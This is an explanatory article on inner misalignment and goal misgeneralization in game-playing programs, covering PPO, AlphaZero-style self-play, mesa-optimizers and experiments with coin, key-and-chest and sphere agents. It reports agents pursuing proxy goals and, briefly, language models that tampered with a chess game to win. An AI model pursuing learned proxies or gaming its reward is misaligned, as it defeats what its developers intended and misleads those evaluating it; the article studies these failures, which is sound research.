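# Inner misalignment in game-playing systems: how a program learns a stand-in for winning, and how the difference is found

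## Background: training a program to win, and what it may learn instead

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the objective that people train a machine-learning program on and the objective it learns. For example, a game-playing program rewarded only for winning can learn to pursue a proxy, something that usually accompanies winning, such as capturing pieces, advancing pawns, collecting keys or moving to the right. While the proxy and winning go together, the program plays well, and someone watching its games cannot tell which of the two it pursues. In an unusual position where the proxy doesn't lead to a win, the program may still pursue it skillfully and lose. Researchers call this visible form of the mismatch goal misgeneralization.

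Games are convenient for studying inner misalignment because their rules define success. The rules of chess specify exactly what checkmate is, so a designer who wants a program to win can reward exactly that. If the trained program still pursues a different goal, a badly specified reward can't be the cause.

### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. In chess, the program receives a position, chooses a legal move, receives the position after the opponent's reply, and continues until the game ends. The training process gives the program a reward, a number that scores what it did, only at the end of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nothing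 for capturing a queen during the game.

The policy, or actor, is the part of the program that chooses moves. For any position, it assigns a probability to each legal move. The value function, or critic, estimates the reward that will follow from the position as a single number. Both are usually neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Sometimes they are two outputs of the same network.

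It is hard to assign credit to individual moves because a game of forty moves a side ends in a single number. Actor-critic methods judge each move against the critic's running estimate of the expected result. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used PPO to train the agents in its video-game experiments.

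In each round of PPO, the current policy plays a fixed number of moves. For each move, the program computes an advantage, the amount by which the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate. If the critic valued a position at 0.2 and the game ended in a win worth 1, the move played there has an advantage of 0.8. Practical versions usually discount later rewards, and if the round stops before the game ends, the critic's estimate stands in for the rest of the game. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make moves with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and to move the critic's estimates closer to the actual results.

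PPO's own contribution is a brake on these changes. Let r be the probability of a move under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let A be its advantage. The algorithm raises the average, over all the moves played, of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good move that had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the brake and −0.39 without it.

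### Self-play and search

Board-game programs usually add look-ahead, which means they consider future moves when choosing the present one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, describes the classic design, which dates from the 1950s. A search function plays out possible continuations, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design. People wrote the evaluation function by hand. In the version of the chess program Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship, the evaluation function was a list of proxies for winning that anyone could read. It added up weighted features of the position, including point values for the pieces, pawn structure and the safety of the king.

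AlphaZero has no such list. A single network takes the board position and puts out both the move probabilities and the value. During training the program ran 800 simulations before each move, each of which walks down a tree of possible continuations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule by which AlphaGo Zero, the program's predecessor in Go, picks its way. In each position s the simulation follows the move a with the largest

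Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after playing the move, P is the probability that the network gave the move, N counts how often the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and c is a constant. The rule favours moves that have turned out well and moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the estimate in the averages for the moves along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result under the rules of chess instead. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

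AlphaZero's training games came from self-play, in which the program takes both sides. It starts from random weights and so from random moves. After each game, training changes the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards z, the final result of the game. The second pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. Silver and colleagues then had the program play 100 games against Stockfish, and it lost none.

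Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess as open-source software. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the design of its networks, describes the training as a cycle in which search improves on the network's play and the network then learns to reproduce the improved play. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu first released in 2019, also learns from self-play and combines a network with search. Both matter for research on wrong goals because anyone can download the networks and examine how they work. The networks can also play without search, and Leela's policy network plays strongly that way, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one such network.

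In this scheme, the result of the game directly trains only the value output. The policy output learns to copy the search, which relies on the value output wherever it cannot reach the end of the game. If the value output wrongly treats some feature of a position as a sign of winning, the search can pass that error on to the policy output. The search also corrects such errors when an actual win or loss is close enough for it to find.

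### What training leaves in the network

Neither method writes a goal into the network. The reward is part of the training process, which adjusts the network's weights so that its moves and estimates do well in the positions that come up. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training ends, the learned program's output no longer depends on the objective used to train it. A chess engine is a partial exception, because the search outside the network still applies the rules of chess to any finished game it reaches. The engine therefore keeps the definition of a win even if the network has learned something else.

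One chess network might favour moves that lead towards checkmate, while another favours moves that win material and gives mate only when the opponent has hardly anything left. If the side with more material wins every training game, both networks earn the same reward, so the reward cannot steer training towards one over the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues make this point about learning systems in general in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022): two settings of the weights can perform equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive biases, which are tendencies built into the network's design and the training method.

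Self-play mainly produces positions that the program's own moves lead to, so a position that neither side would enter may hardly ever occur. Even forty-four million games may therefore not expose a difference between winning and the stand-in the program has learned.

### From mesa-optimizers to goal misgeneralization

Concern about inner misalignment predates the experiments on it. Langosco and colleagues trace it to informal discussions from 2016 onwards, some of which used the name "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that name, and their paper introduced much of the subject's vocabulary. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion it uses to select a network the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected reward. Training may produce a network that itself searches among options and scores them by an objective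 represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The network's internal objective, which no programmer specified, is called the mesa-objective.

This creates two alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the designers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The paper illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an imaginary maze game in which a program earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program may reliably navigate to the red objects.

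Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They distinguish it from the mesa-objective because a system's behaviour can serve an objective without the system searching for ways to achieve it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without running any optimization.

Researchers who first looked for this failure in trained agents called it a failure of "objective robustness", meaning that an agent kept its skill in a new situation but not its objective. An early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used this term. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco's group adopted it, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and partly to avoid having two names for the same thing.

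The new term also dropped the requirement that the network be an optimizer. Nobody can tell from a network's moves whether it searches internally, so an experimenter who kept the requirement would have to settle that hard question before reporting a wrong goal. The failure can also occur without search. A network that has learned little more than a tendency to head right will run past its target as surely as one that plans the route. Shah and colleagues therefore require only behaviour that fits a goal, without explicit search or an internal representation of the goal. Langosco and colleagues add that they wanted to stress the connection with generalization, the study of how learned programs carry over to new situations.

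The papers do not quite agree on how mesa-optimization relates to the newer term, goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues class the first as a type of the second. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, since a mesa-optimizer might pursue the correct objective, perhaps by means that nobody wants, and a network without any internal search might pursue a wrong one. The second account seems better, because an internal search does not by itself make the objective wrong. "Inner misalignment" is also used more loosely now. For Hubinger and colleagues, the inner problem arises only with mesa-optimizers, whereas Shah and colleagues apply the phrase to any gap between the training objective and the objective shown by the system's behaviour.

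Hubinger and colleagues had a reason to expect a program to keep pursuing the wrong objective after a distribution shift, a change in the kind of situations the program meets. They reasoned that a mesa-optimizer chooses its actions by searching for ones that serve its objective, though they conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for such consistency. The change to a definition based on behaviour alone removed this reason and left open the question of what happens inside the network.

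The term is now used well beyond games, but the standard example still comes from one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still explains the problem using the coin-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old location.

### A bad reward, a lost skill and a wrong goal

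A program can also fail because its reward favors the wrong behavior, a problem that needs a different remedy. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward misspecification. Suppose a designer finds checkmates too rare in early training and gives a chess program one point for every piece it captures. The program might learn to pass up a quick mate so that it can first capture all fifteen of the opponent's other pieces. Another example is the 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues, in which language models told to beat a chess engine tampered with the game instead. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites it as a case of specification gaming.

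Shah and colleagues illustrate the other failures with two examples from one game. An agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order the game picks at random. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. During training, an expert partner program often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

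When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the agent could no longer play competently after the change.

They then left the view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around obstacles as well as before, but it used that skill to follow its new partner from one wrong sphere to the next, losing reward. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to change course. The reward had been correct throughout and was never given for following a partner, although a separate part of the training did teach the network to predict where the partner was. Nobody had designed the agent to show this. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) recount in *How undesired goals can arise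 with correct rewards* that the example came out of earlier work on how agents learn from one another.

The training reward helps to tell these cases apart. The piece-capturing chess program scores high on it, while an agent with a wrong goal scores low, as Langosco and colleagues note. A program that has lost its skill also scores low, so an observer has to check whether the behaviour is still coherent to distinguish it from an agent with a wrong goal. Skilful pursuit of a wrong goal can also do more damage than a loss of skill. In the sphere game, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert finished far below zero.

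*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a program can have both a bad reward and a wrong goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to pursue only the queen, if capturing the queen usually made the other pieces easier to capture. Correcting the reward so that it measured winning could still leave the program pursuing the queen.

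## How training comes to select a proxy

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the program to learn a skill that carries over to new situations. A program trained on only one maze can memorize a sequence of moves that fails in any other maze, which is a capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and diverge from it later. Because the program earned high reward in training, any objective it appears to pursue must have correlated with reward there.

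Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting both doesn't guarantee that a program will learn the wrong goal. A chess program could train on millions of varied games in which the side with more material always won, and still learn to play for checkmate.

### Why the reward leaves the choice open

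If a network that plays for mate and one that plays for material choose the same moves in every training position, they receive the same rewards, so the reward doesn't favor either objective. An update may still change their weights differently, because the weights were different to begin with.

Hubinger and colleagues write this as two nested choices, for a network that itself searches for the best policy by its own objective:

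θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective, O_base. The network's own objective, O_mesa, affects the score only through the policy it produces, so two objectives that produce the same policy get the same score.

This can happen even when the training situations contain enough information to distinguish the objectives. In an example from the same paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A program that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training that scores only button presses doesn't use that information.

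A network trained to predict reward would have to use it, since the network would make errors if it expected the reward at the moment of the press. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that training a model to predict the reward, and leaving the search to ordinary code, could remove some sources of misalignment. They add that training would still not fully determine what such a model predicts in other situations. For example, if the side ahead in material went on to win every training game, a value function could predict all of those results correctly by counting pieces.

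### The argument as a lemma

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the argument a formal statement. Their main subject is how to train a system to report honestly what it has learned about the world, but the lemma applies to training in general. Let U be the reward used in training, Ũ a proxy, and S the set of distributions of situations available for training. An agent, in their sense, is a rule that supplies a policy for every distribution σ. It is robustly capable on S if its policy is optimal for each σ in S. Two definitions describe the trouble:

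- Goal-environment ambiguity: for every σ in S, the policies that are optimal for U are exactly those that are optimal for Ũ.
- Substantial divergence: for some distribution σ′, every policy that is optimal for Ũ earns far less U than the best policy does.

The lemma applies to any training method that could output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method could output an agent that misgeneralizes.

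The proof uses an agent Γ that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. The two objectives share their optimal policies on S, so Γ is also optimal for U there. Training may therefore output Γ. On σ′, its policy is still optimal for Ũ, so it earns far less U than it could. The distribution σ′ must lie outside S, because no such gap exists inside S.

The lemma assumes perfect play in training and an exact match between the two sets of optimal policies. It also assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, by which Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may return either one. Combined with the premise that the proxy-pursuing agent performs perfectly in training, this last assumption already contains the conclusion. The lemma also gives no probability for the bad outcome. It still helps identify the possible remedies. Developers can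 add situations to S that separate the objectives, or find a training method that favours one agent on grounds other than its behaviour in S.

The proof needs only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the real reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on this weaker condition. An example is the proxy "win with the queen still on the board", in training positions where such a win is always available. Some winning policies give up the queen, so they are optimal for the real reward but not for the proxy. But every policy that is optimal for the proxy wins, so training never penalizes it.

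### The same problem in reverse

In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour, for instance by watching an expert's games to work out what the expert is playing for. Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues compare their problem to this difficulty. Amin and Singh, who analysed it in 2016, distinguished two causes.

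Representational unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward don't change how it ranks policies. For example, the ranking stays the same if the reward for a chess win changes from 1 to 2 and the reward for a loss from -1 to -2. Nobody can recover the original scale from play, but choosing moves doesn't require it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would favour different behaviour in other situations. This second kind can lead to goal misgeneralization when the agent meets those situations only after training.

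In inverse reinforcement learning the observer doesn't know the reward, whereas the designers of the game experiments know it exactly, because they wrote it, but don't know what the network has learned from it. If they have thought of the proxy, they can construct a situation that distinguishes it from the reward and train the network on that situation.

### A proxy that fails once in 200 levels

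So far the proxy has matched the intended objective perfectly in training, but a small mismatch may not be enough to remove it. In an invented example, an agent plays randomly generated levels of a game and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin lies at the far end in 199 levels out of 200. In the remaining level, called a distinguishing level, it lies elsewhere, and an agent that heads for the far end misses it and earns nothing. If both policies otherwise play perfectly, heading for the far end earns an average of 9.95 per level, and heading for the coin earns 10.

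The coin-seeking policy averages 10 per level, and the end-seeking policy averages 0.5% less, or 9.95, because it misses the reward of 10 on one level in 200. If the training algorithm updates the weights after every 64 episodes, about 73% of batches (0.995^64) will contain no level that distinguishes the two policies, so the rewards in those batches won't penalize the proxy. A developer who tested a finished end-seeking agent on 100 fresh levels would see a perfect score about 61% of the time.

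Suppose training stops once the agent's average is within 1% of the best possible, which here means 9.9 or above. The end-seeking policy averages 9.95, so it qualifies, and it would still qualify if the distinguishing levels were twice as common. If the agent then moves to a game in which the coin is never at the far end, its average falls to 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general form of this result. Rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their larger share in later use, ε the tolerance within which training counts as finished, and C the shortfall that makes a level count as distinguishing. If

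α ≤ ε

then some policy is within ε of the optimum in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in later use, and there falls short of the best possible result by more than β · C. In the example α is 0.005 and ε is 0.01. The theorem shows that such a policy passes, but does not show that training will find it, because the proof leaves inductive bias out. (Their remedy, minimax regret training, concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could earn.)

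In this example, the agent would meet about 320 distinguishing levels over 1,000 batches. On each one, the critic predicts a reward of about 10 and the agent gets 0, so the moves that led past the coin have an advantage of about −10 and become less probable. A perfect proxy would never produce this penalty, however long training lasted. Here, enough training could remove the proxy, but the penalty doesn't show which moves would have reached the coin, and correcting other errors may raise the average reward more. If bad jumps make the agent fail 2 levels in 100, correcting them adds 0.2 per level, four times as much as correcting the goal.

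### Simplicity and the order of learning

When two objectives earn the same or nearly the same reward, which one the network adopts depends on which it learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features, or features that suit the network's inductive bias. In the coin game, the actor and critic learned different proxies from the same levels and rewards, which is some evidence that the training data alone do not determine the proxy.

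Hubinger and colleagues give a counting argument that a bias toward simplicity favors proxies. Many objectives agree with the intended one in training but only a few agree with it everywhere, so the simplest objective that fits training is probably a proxy. The strength of this argument depends on how complicated the intended objective is. The intended objective "reach the coin" is hardly longer than the proxy "reach the end of the level". In chess, the rule for checkmate takes one sentence, but to apply it a network has to check that no legal reply saves the king, while a material count only adds up the pieces on the board. The relevant kind of simplicity is probably how easily the network can compute a feature, and the length of the feature's description in English is a poor guide to that.

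The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a geometric reason why training might favour simpler goals. In a space with three adjustable weights, a behaviour that fixes one of them leaves a whole surface of solutions, while a behaviour that fixes two leaves only a line. Training that starts from a random point seems more likely to end on the surface. If simpler goals fix fewer weights, training should find them more often. The post presents this as an intuition and suggests experiments that might test it, such as retraining a few hundred perturbed copies of a network and examining where they end up. Its application to the coin game is weaker, because it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal contains the first, so it must be more complex, but it isn't the goal the designers intended, which was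 only to reach the coin.

A comment under the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that parts of a network that are useful by themselves tend to develop first, because training adjusts each part to improve the score given what the other parts already do. To pursue a proxy, a network must predict how its moves affect the proxy. To pursue the real objective by way of the proxy, it must also track how the proxy affects the real objective, which brings no benefit until it can predict the effect of its moves on the proxy.

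The post describes an experiment that fits this account. An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped any tree it found, but later it chopped only when more than six remained, close to the best policy of keeping seven or eight alive. It could continue to improve because overcutting kept reducing its reward. An agent that first learns a perfect proxy loses no reward in training by following it, so it may stay with it.

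### Can simplicity predict anything?

All these arguments risk being circular. If the only evidence that a feature is simple for a network is that the network learned it, then "it learned the simpler feature" only restates the result. Human judgement of what looks simple is no substitute, because one maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues generalized by colour rather than shape, while later maze agents mostly favoured shape. Simplicity explains the result only if a measure of it based on some agents also predicts the goals of others.

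In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a small maze. Some agents had a second training stage with a different target. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and counted which object it reached first across 100 mazes per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time.

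Brown and Young then built a small model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history alone. It describes an object by a list of features φ and gives it the value φ · Sw. The numbers w change during simulated training, and the fixed table S, called the saliency matrix, sets how strongly each feature takes part in learning. If w starts at zero and training on a target g runs to completion, another object φ′ ends up with the value

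(1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀg) / ‖Sᵀg‖²

where 1/τ is the value of the target itself. As an invented example, take a target with two features, one twice as salient as the other and neither affecting the other. An object that shares only the more salient feature receives 4/5 of the target's value, and an object that shares only the other receives 1/5. A modest difference in salience can therefore produce a strong preference, although both features predicted the reward equally well.

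In the model, an early goal can also block a later one. Each stage of training raises the target's value only until it reaches 1/τ. If the agent already values one feature of a new target, the target starts closer to that limit, so its other feature gains less value. Brown and Young also found that when the two targets shared a feature, the trained agents valued the second target's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. The same process might operate within a single stage of training. If an agent learns to head for the end of the level before it learns to recognize the coin, it already earns nearly all the reward, so little is left to reinforce pursuing the coin. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment varied the order of whole tasks.

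When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two. At least in these mazes, salience therefore helps predict new outcomes as well as describe known ones. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than the blocking effect might suggest. The experiment used one network design, one training algorithm and one random start per agent. The saliency matrix has to be fitted to the choices of trained agents, so the model can use measured preferences to predict the effects of new training histories, but it doesn't explain why one feature was more salient to the network than another.

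### Denser feedback

Langosco and colleagues' other proposed cause is density, meaning how often an agent has the chance to achieve something. A chess program can capture several pieces in a game but can checkmate only once. This difference alone doesn't explain why the program would learn to pursue captures, since it gets no reward for them.

The value function, or critic, can reinforce a capture before the game is won. Suppose the critic has learned that winning a rook raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.6. If a round of training stops soon after the capture, the critic's estimate is used in place of the final result, and the capturing move gets an advantage of about 0.5. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare such learned predictions to secondary rewards in animals, where a signal that reliably precedes food becomes rewarding itself.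 This can explain why a habit of capturing forms early, but it doesn't explain why the habit would persist in positions where captures lose, unless such positions are too rare in training to correct the critic.

Singh and co-authors showed in 2010 that a learner with limited abilities can earn more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. In one of their experiments, an agent searched for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. It could see a worm only from the same square, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent planned its moves with a learned model of the grid, but the model treated the current observation as a complete description of the situation, so it could not account for which corridors the agent had just checked.

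The experimenters compared three reward functions over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate 1.09 worms on average. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. An agent with no reward moved at random and ate 60.5. The best reward function they found gave a small weight (0.147) to eating and a large one (0.989) to actions the agent had not recently taken in the same situation. With that reward, the agent ate 408.7 worms because it kept exploring systematically.

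The proxy helped by making up for a specific weakness in the agent. Singh and colleagues contrast it with what reinforcement learning researchers call a shaping reward, a bonus that can speed up learning but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the worm experiment, the agent could not reach the best policy for the true reward, so a useful bonus had to change its behaviour permanently. In a second experiment, where food was hidden in boxes, some reward functions took the proxy too far. The agent opened boxes more often than it did under the best reward function, but didn't take the time to eat.

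This result is weaker evidence that training selects proxies than it first seems. An outer search tried many reward functions, measured how many worms the agent ate under each, and gave it the best one, so the agent didn't adopt a proxy after training on the true reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) defines the task in the same two layers, with the outer layer finding the internal reward that makes a learner collect the most true reward over its lifetime. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the learner receives only the true reward.

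Hubinger and colleagues make a related argument that closes part of this gap. They treat the training algorithm as the outer search and the network as the limited learner. A network that plans its moves has limited computation for each one. If its objective already contains good proxies, it can use that computation for planning instead of working out each time what leads to the final goal. They give the example of a child whose only objective is to spread its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Valuing material could save computation in the same way for a chess network that plans. The argument is much weaker for a network that reacts to each position without planning, since it has little computation to save.

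A direct test of density would keep the correlation between proxy and reward fixed during training and vary only how often the agent could achieve the proxy. Langosco and colleagues did not test this in their experiment with agents that collected keys to open chests. They changed the ratio of keys to chests only between training and testing, so they offer density as one possible reason the agent learned to collect keys.

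## Subgoals pursued for their own sake: pieces, pawns, keys and shields

Many proxies are useful steps towards the intended objective. Capturing pieces helps a chess program win, and collecting keys helps an agent open chests. A program may keep taking such a step for its own sake after the step has stopped helping.

### Side effects and means

Hubinger and colleagues classify these proxies by their causal relation to the intended objective. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy achieves the intended objective as a by-product. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training. If it later gets a chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, so that it can sweep again.

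A chess program that pursues captures fits this description. Taking pieces weakens the opponent, who then usually loses. The equivalent of scattering dust would be to let an enemy pawn reach the far end of the board and become a queen, so that the program can capture a piece usually valued at nine points instead of one.

In instrumental alignment, a program pursues the intended objective because achieving it brings about the proxy. For example, suppose a robot's objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans the floor. In a room with a potted plant, it might vacuum up the soil instead. A chess program might similarly have the objective of leaving its opponent without a legal move. Checkmate does this, so the program plays for checkmate. But stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not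 in check, also achieves that objective.

The word "instrumental" can cause confusion. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal because keys are a means of opening chests, but Hubinger and colleagues would classify an agent that pursues keys for their own sake as side-effect aligned.

A proxy can also correlate with the intended objective because a third factor promotes both. Well-placed pieces, for example, make it easier to capture the opponent's pieces and to attack the king. A program that pursues captures would learn to place its pieces well, and it could win by attacking the king even in games where the captures made little difference.

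Hubinger and colleagues describe two further ways in which a program can look aligned in training. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the intended objective exactly and pursues a close copy. In suboptimality alignment, the program has a wrong objective but behaves as intended because of some limitation. They imagine a robot that aims to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans a room because it wrongly predicts that the dirt it removes will cease to exist, and it stops cleaning once its predictions improve.

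A chess program that tries to capture as many points' worth of pieces as possible could behave well for a similar reason. It might take an enemy pawn at once because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see that it could let the pawn promote and capture a queen instead. With more time per move, the same program might start letting pawns promote. More computing power could therefore reveal a wrong goal even if the program is given the same positions.

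### Two chess positions

Two simple endgames show how a capture or a new queen can throw away a win. Both are invented examples, not records of engine play. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column, a to h from White's left, and a number for its row, 1 to 8 from White's side.

In the first position, White has a king on b6 and a queen on c1. Black has a king on a8 and a knight on f4. It is White's move.

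White can take the knight with the queen (1.Qxf4), but that produces stalemate. The black king isn't in check, but it has nowhere to go because the queen controls b8 and the white king controls a7 and b7. Black has no other piece to move. Moving the queen to c8 instead would be checkmate, because the queen would attack the king along the back row and the knight cannot reach b8 to block.

A program that takes pieces whenever it can would play 1.Qxf4, the only capture on the board, rather than give checkmate, which would leave the knight uncaptured. A program that counts material would also take the knight, because with a queen worth nine points and a knight three, the capture raises White's lead from six points to nine.

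In the second position, White has a king on c6 and a pawn on c7, Black has only a king on a7, and White is to move. A pawn that reaches the last row must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Players nearly always choose the queen because it is the strongest.

Here 1.c8=Q is stalemate. The new queen controls a8, b8 and a6, and the white king controls b6 and b7. If the pawn becomes a rook instead (1.c8=R), the a6 square stays free, because a rook doesn't attack diagonally. The black king must go there, and 2.Ra8 is checkmate.

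A program that had learned to make a queen as soon as possible would draw this position. One that had learned to promote pawns to any piece might avoid the draw by choosing a rook. A program that had learned to make queens, but not necessarily at once, could also win by first moving its king to d7, which guards the pawn and frees the black king to move, and then promoting to a queen.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such cases "possibly" distinguishing, meaning that at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly by the real goal, while others may do well. A draw in the second position would be evidence that a program pursues queens, but a win would not rule it out.

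Ordinary games seldom expose either proxy. Stalemate requires that the opponent have no legal move, and for most of a game the opponent has several pieces and pawns that can move. A safe capture then usually improves the chance of winning, and a new queen usually improves it more than a new rook would.

When stalemates occur in training, they lower the program's reward. If a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth 0, a critic that predicted a win would be wrong by nearly a full point. But the network could reduce this error by learning a narrow exception, such as not capturing the last enemy piece when the enemy king has no moves, and still overvalue captures everywhere else.

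Search makes the proxy even harder to see. In the first position, an engine like AlphaZero only needs to look one move ahead to find that the capture draws and 1.Qc8 is checkmate. It would almost certainly play the mate even if its network gave the capture a much higher probability. To find out what the network itself has learned, an experimenter would have to let it choose moves without search.

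### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a small maze game meant to produce this kind of failure in a trained agent. The agent picks up any key it walks over. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, it uses up the key to open the chest, which is the only way to earn a reward.

Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with few keys and many chests. The agent would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key, so it might learn just to collect keys. In a larger maze with many keys and few chests, it would then spend its time on keys and earn little reward. To check this, Barnett proposed writing two programs by hand, one to collect keys as well as possible and one to open chests as well as possible, and seeing which the trained agent resembled more.

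Barnett presented the game as a way to create a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches among options using its own objective. One reader objected that collecting keys might not show this, because the agent's policy could be too simple to count as a search, such as walking towards the nearest key. The reader still thought the game would demonstrate a failure of inner alignment. Another reader asked why internal search mattered, when the danger comes from an agent whose skill carries over to new situations but whose objective doesn't.

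A further comment predicted that the result would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that sees the whole maze can more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a strategy that also works when keys are plentiful. An agent that sees only nearby squares has to explore, and it would do well in training by picking up every key it sees.

Langosco and colleagues built the game for their 2022 experiments by adapting Heist, a maze game from Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new levels automatically. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

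In the test levels, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The screen showed the keys it was carrying as icons in the top right corner. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these icons and left the remaining chests closed. Its network had no memory and received one image at a time, so the icons were its only information about how many keys it held. It may have learned to respond to the picture of a key without fully distinguishing keys in the maze from the icons.

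The change in the ratio of keys to chests matters because it changes what an additional key is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the game in 2025, used levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Every key lets the agent open another chest in the first kind of level, but only the first three do in the second. An agent that learned from the first kind that a key is always worth about one chest would be wrong about seven of the ten keys in the second.

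Langosco and colleagues describe their agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". Barnett had imagined an agent that only collected keys, but this one had to open chests in training because only chests earned a reward. Its mistake was to rank keys above chests.

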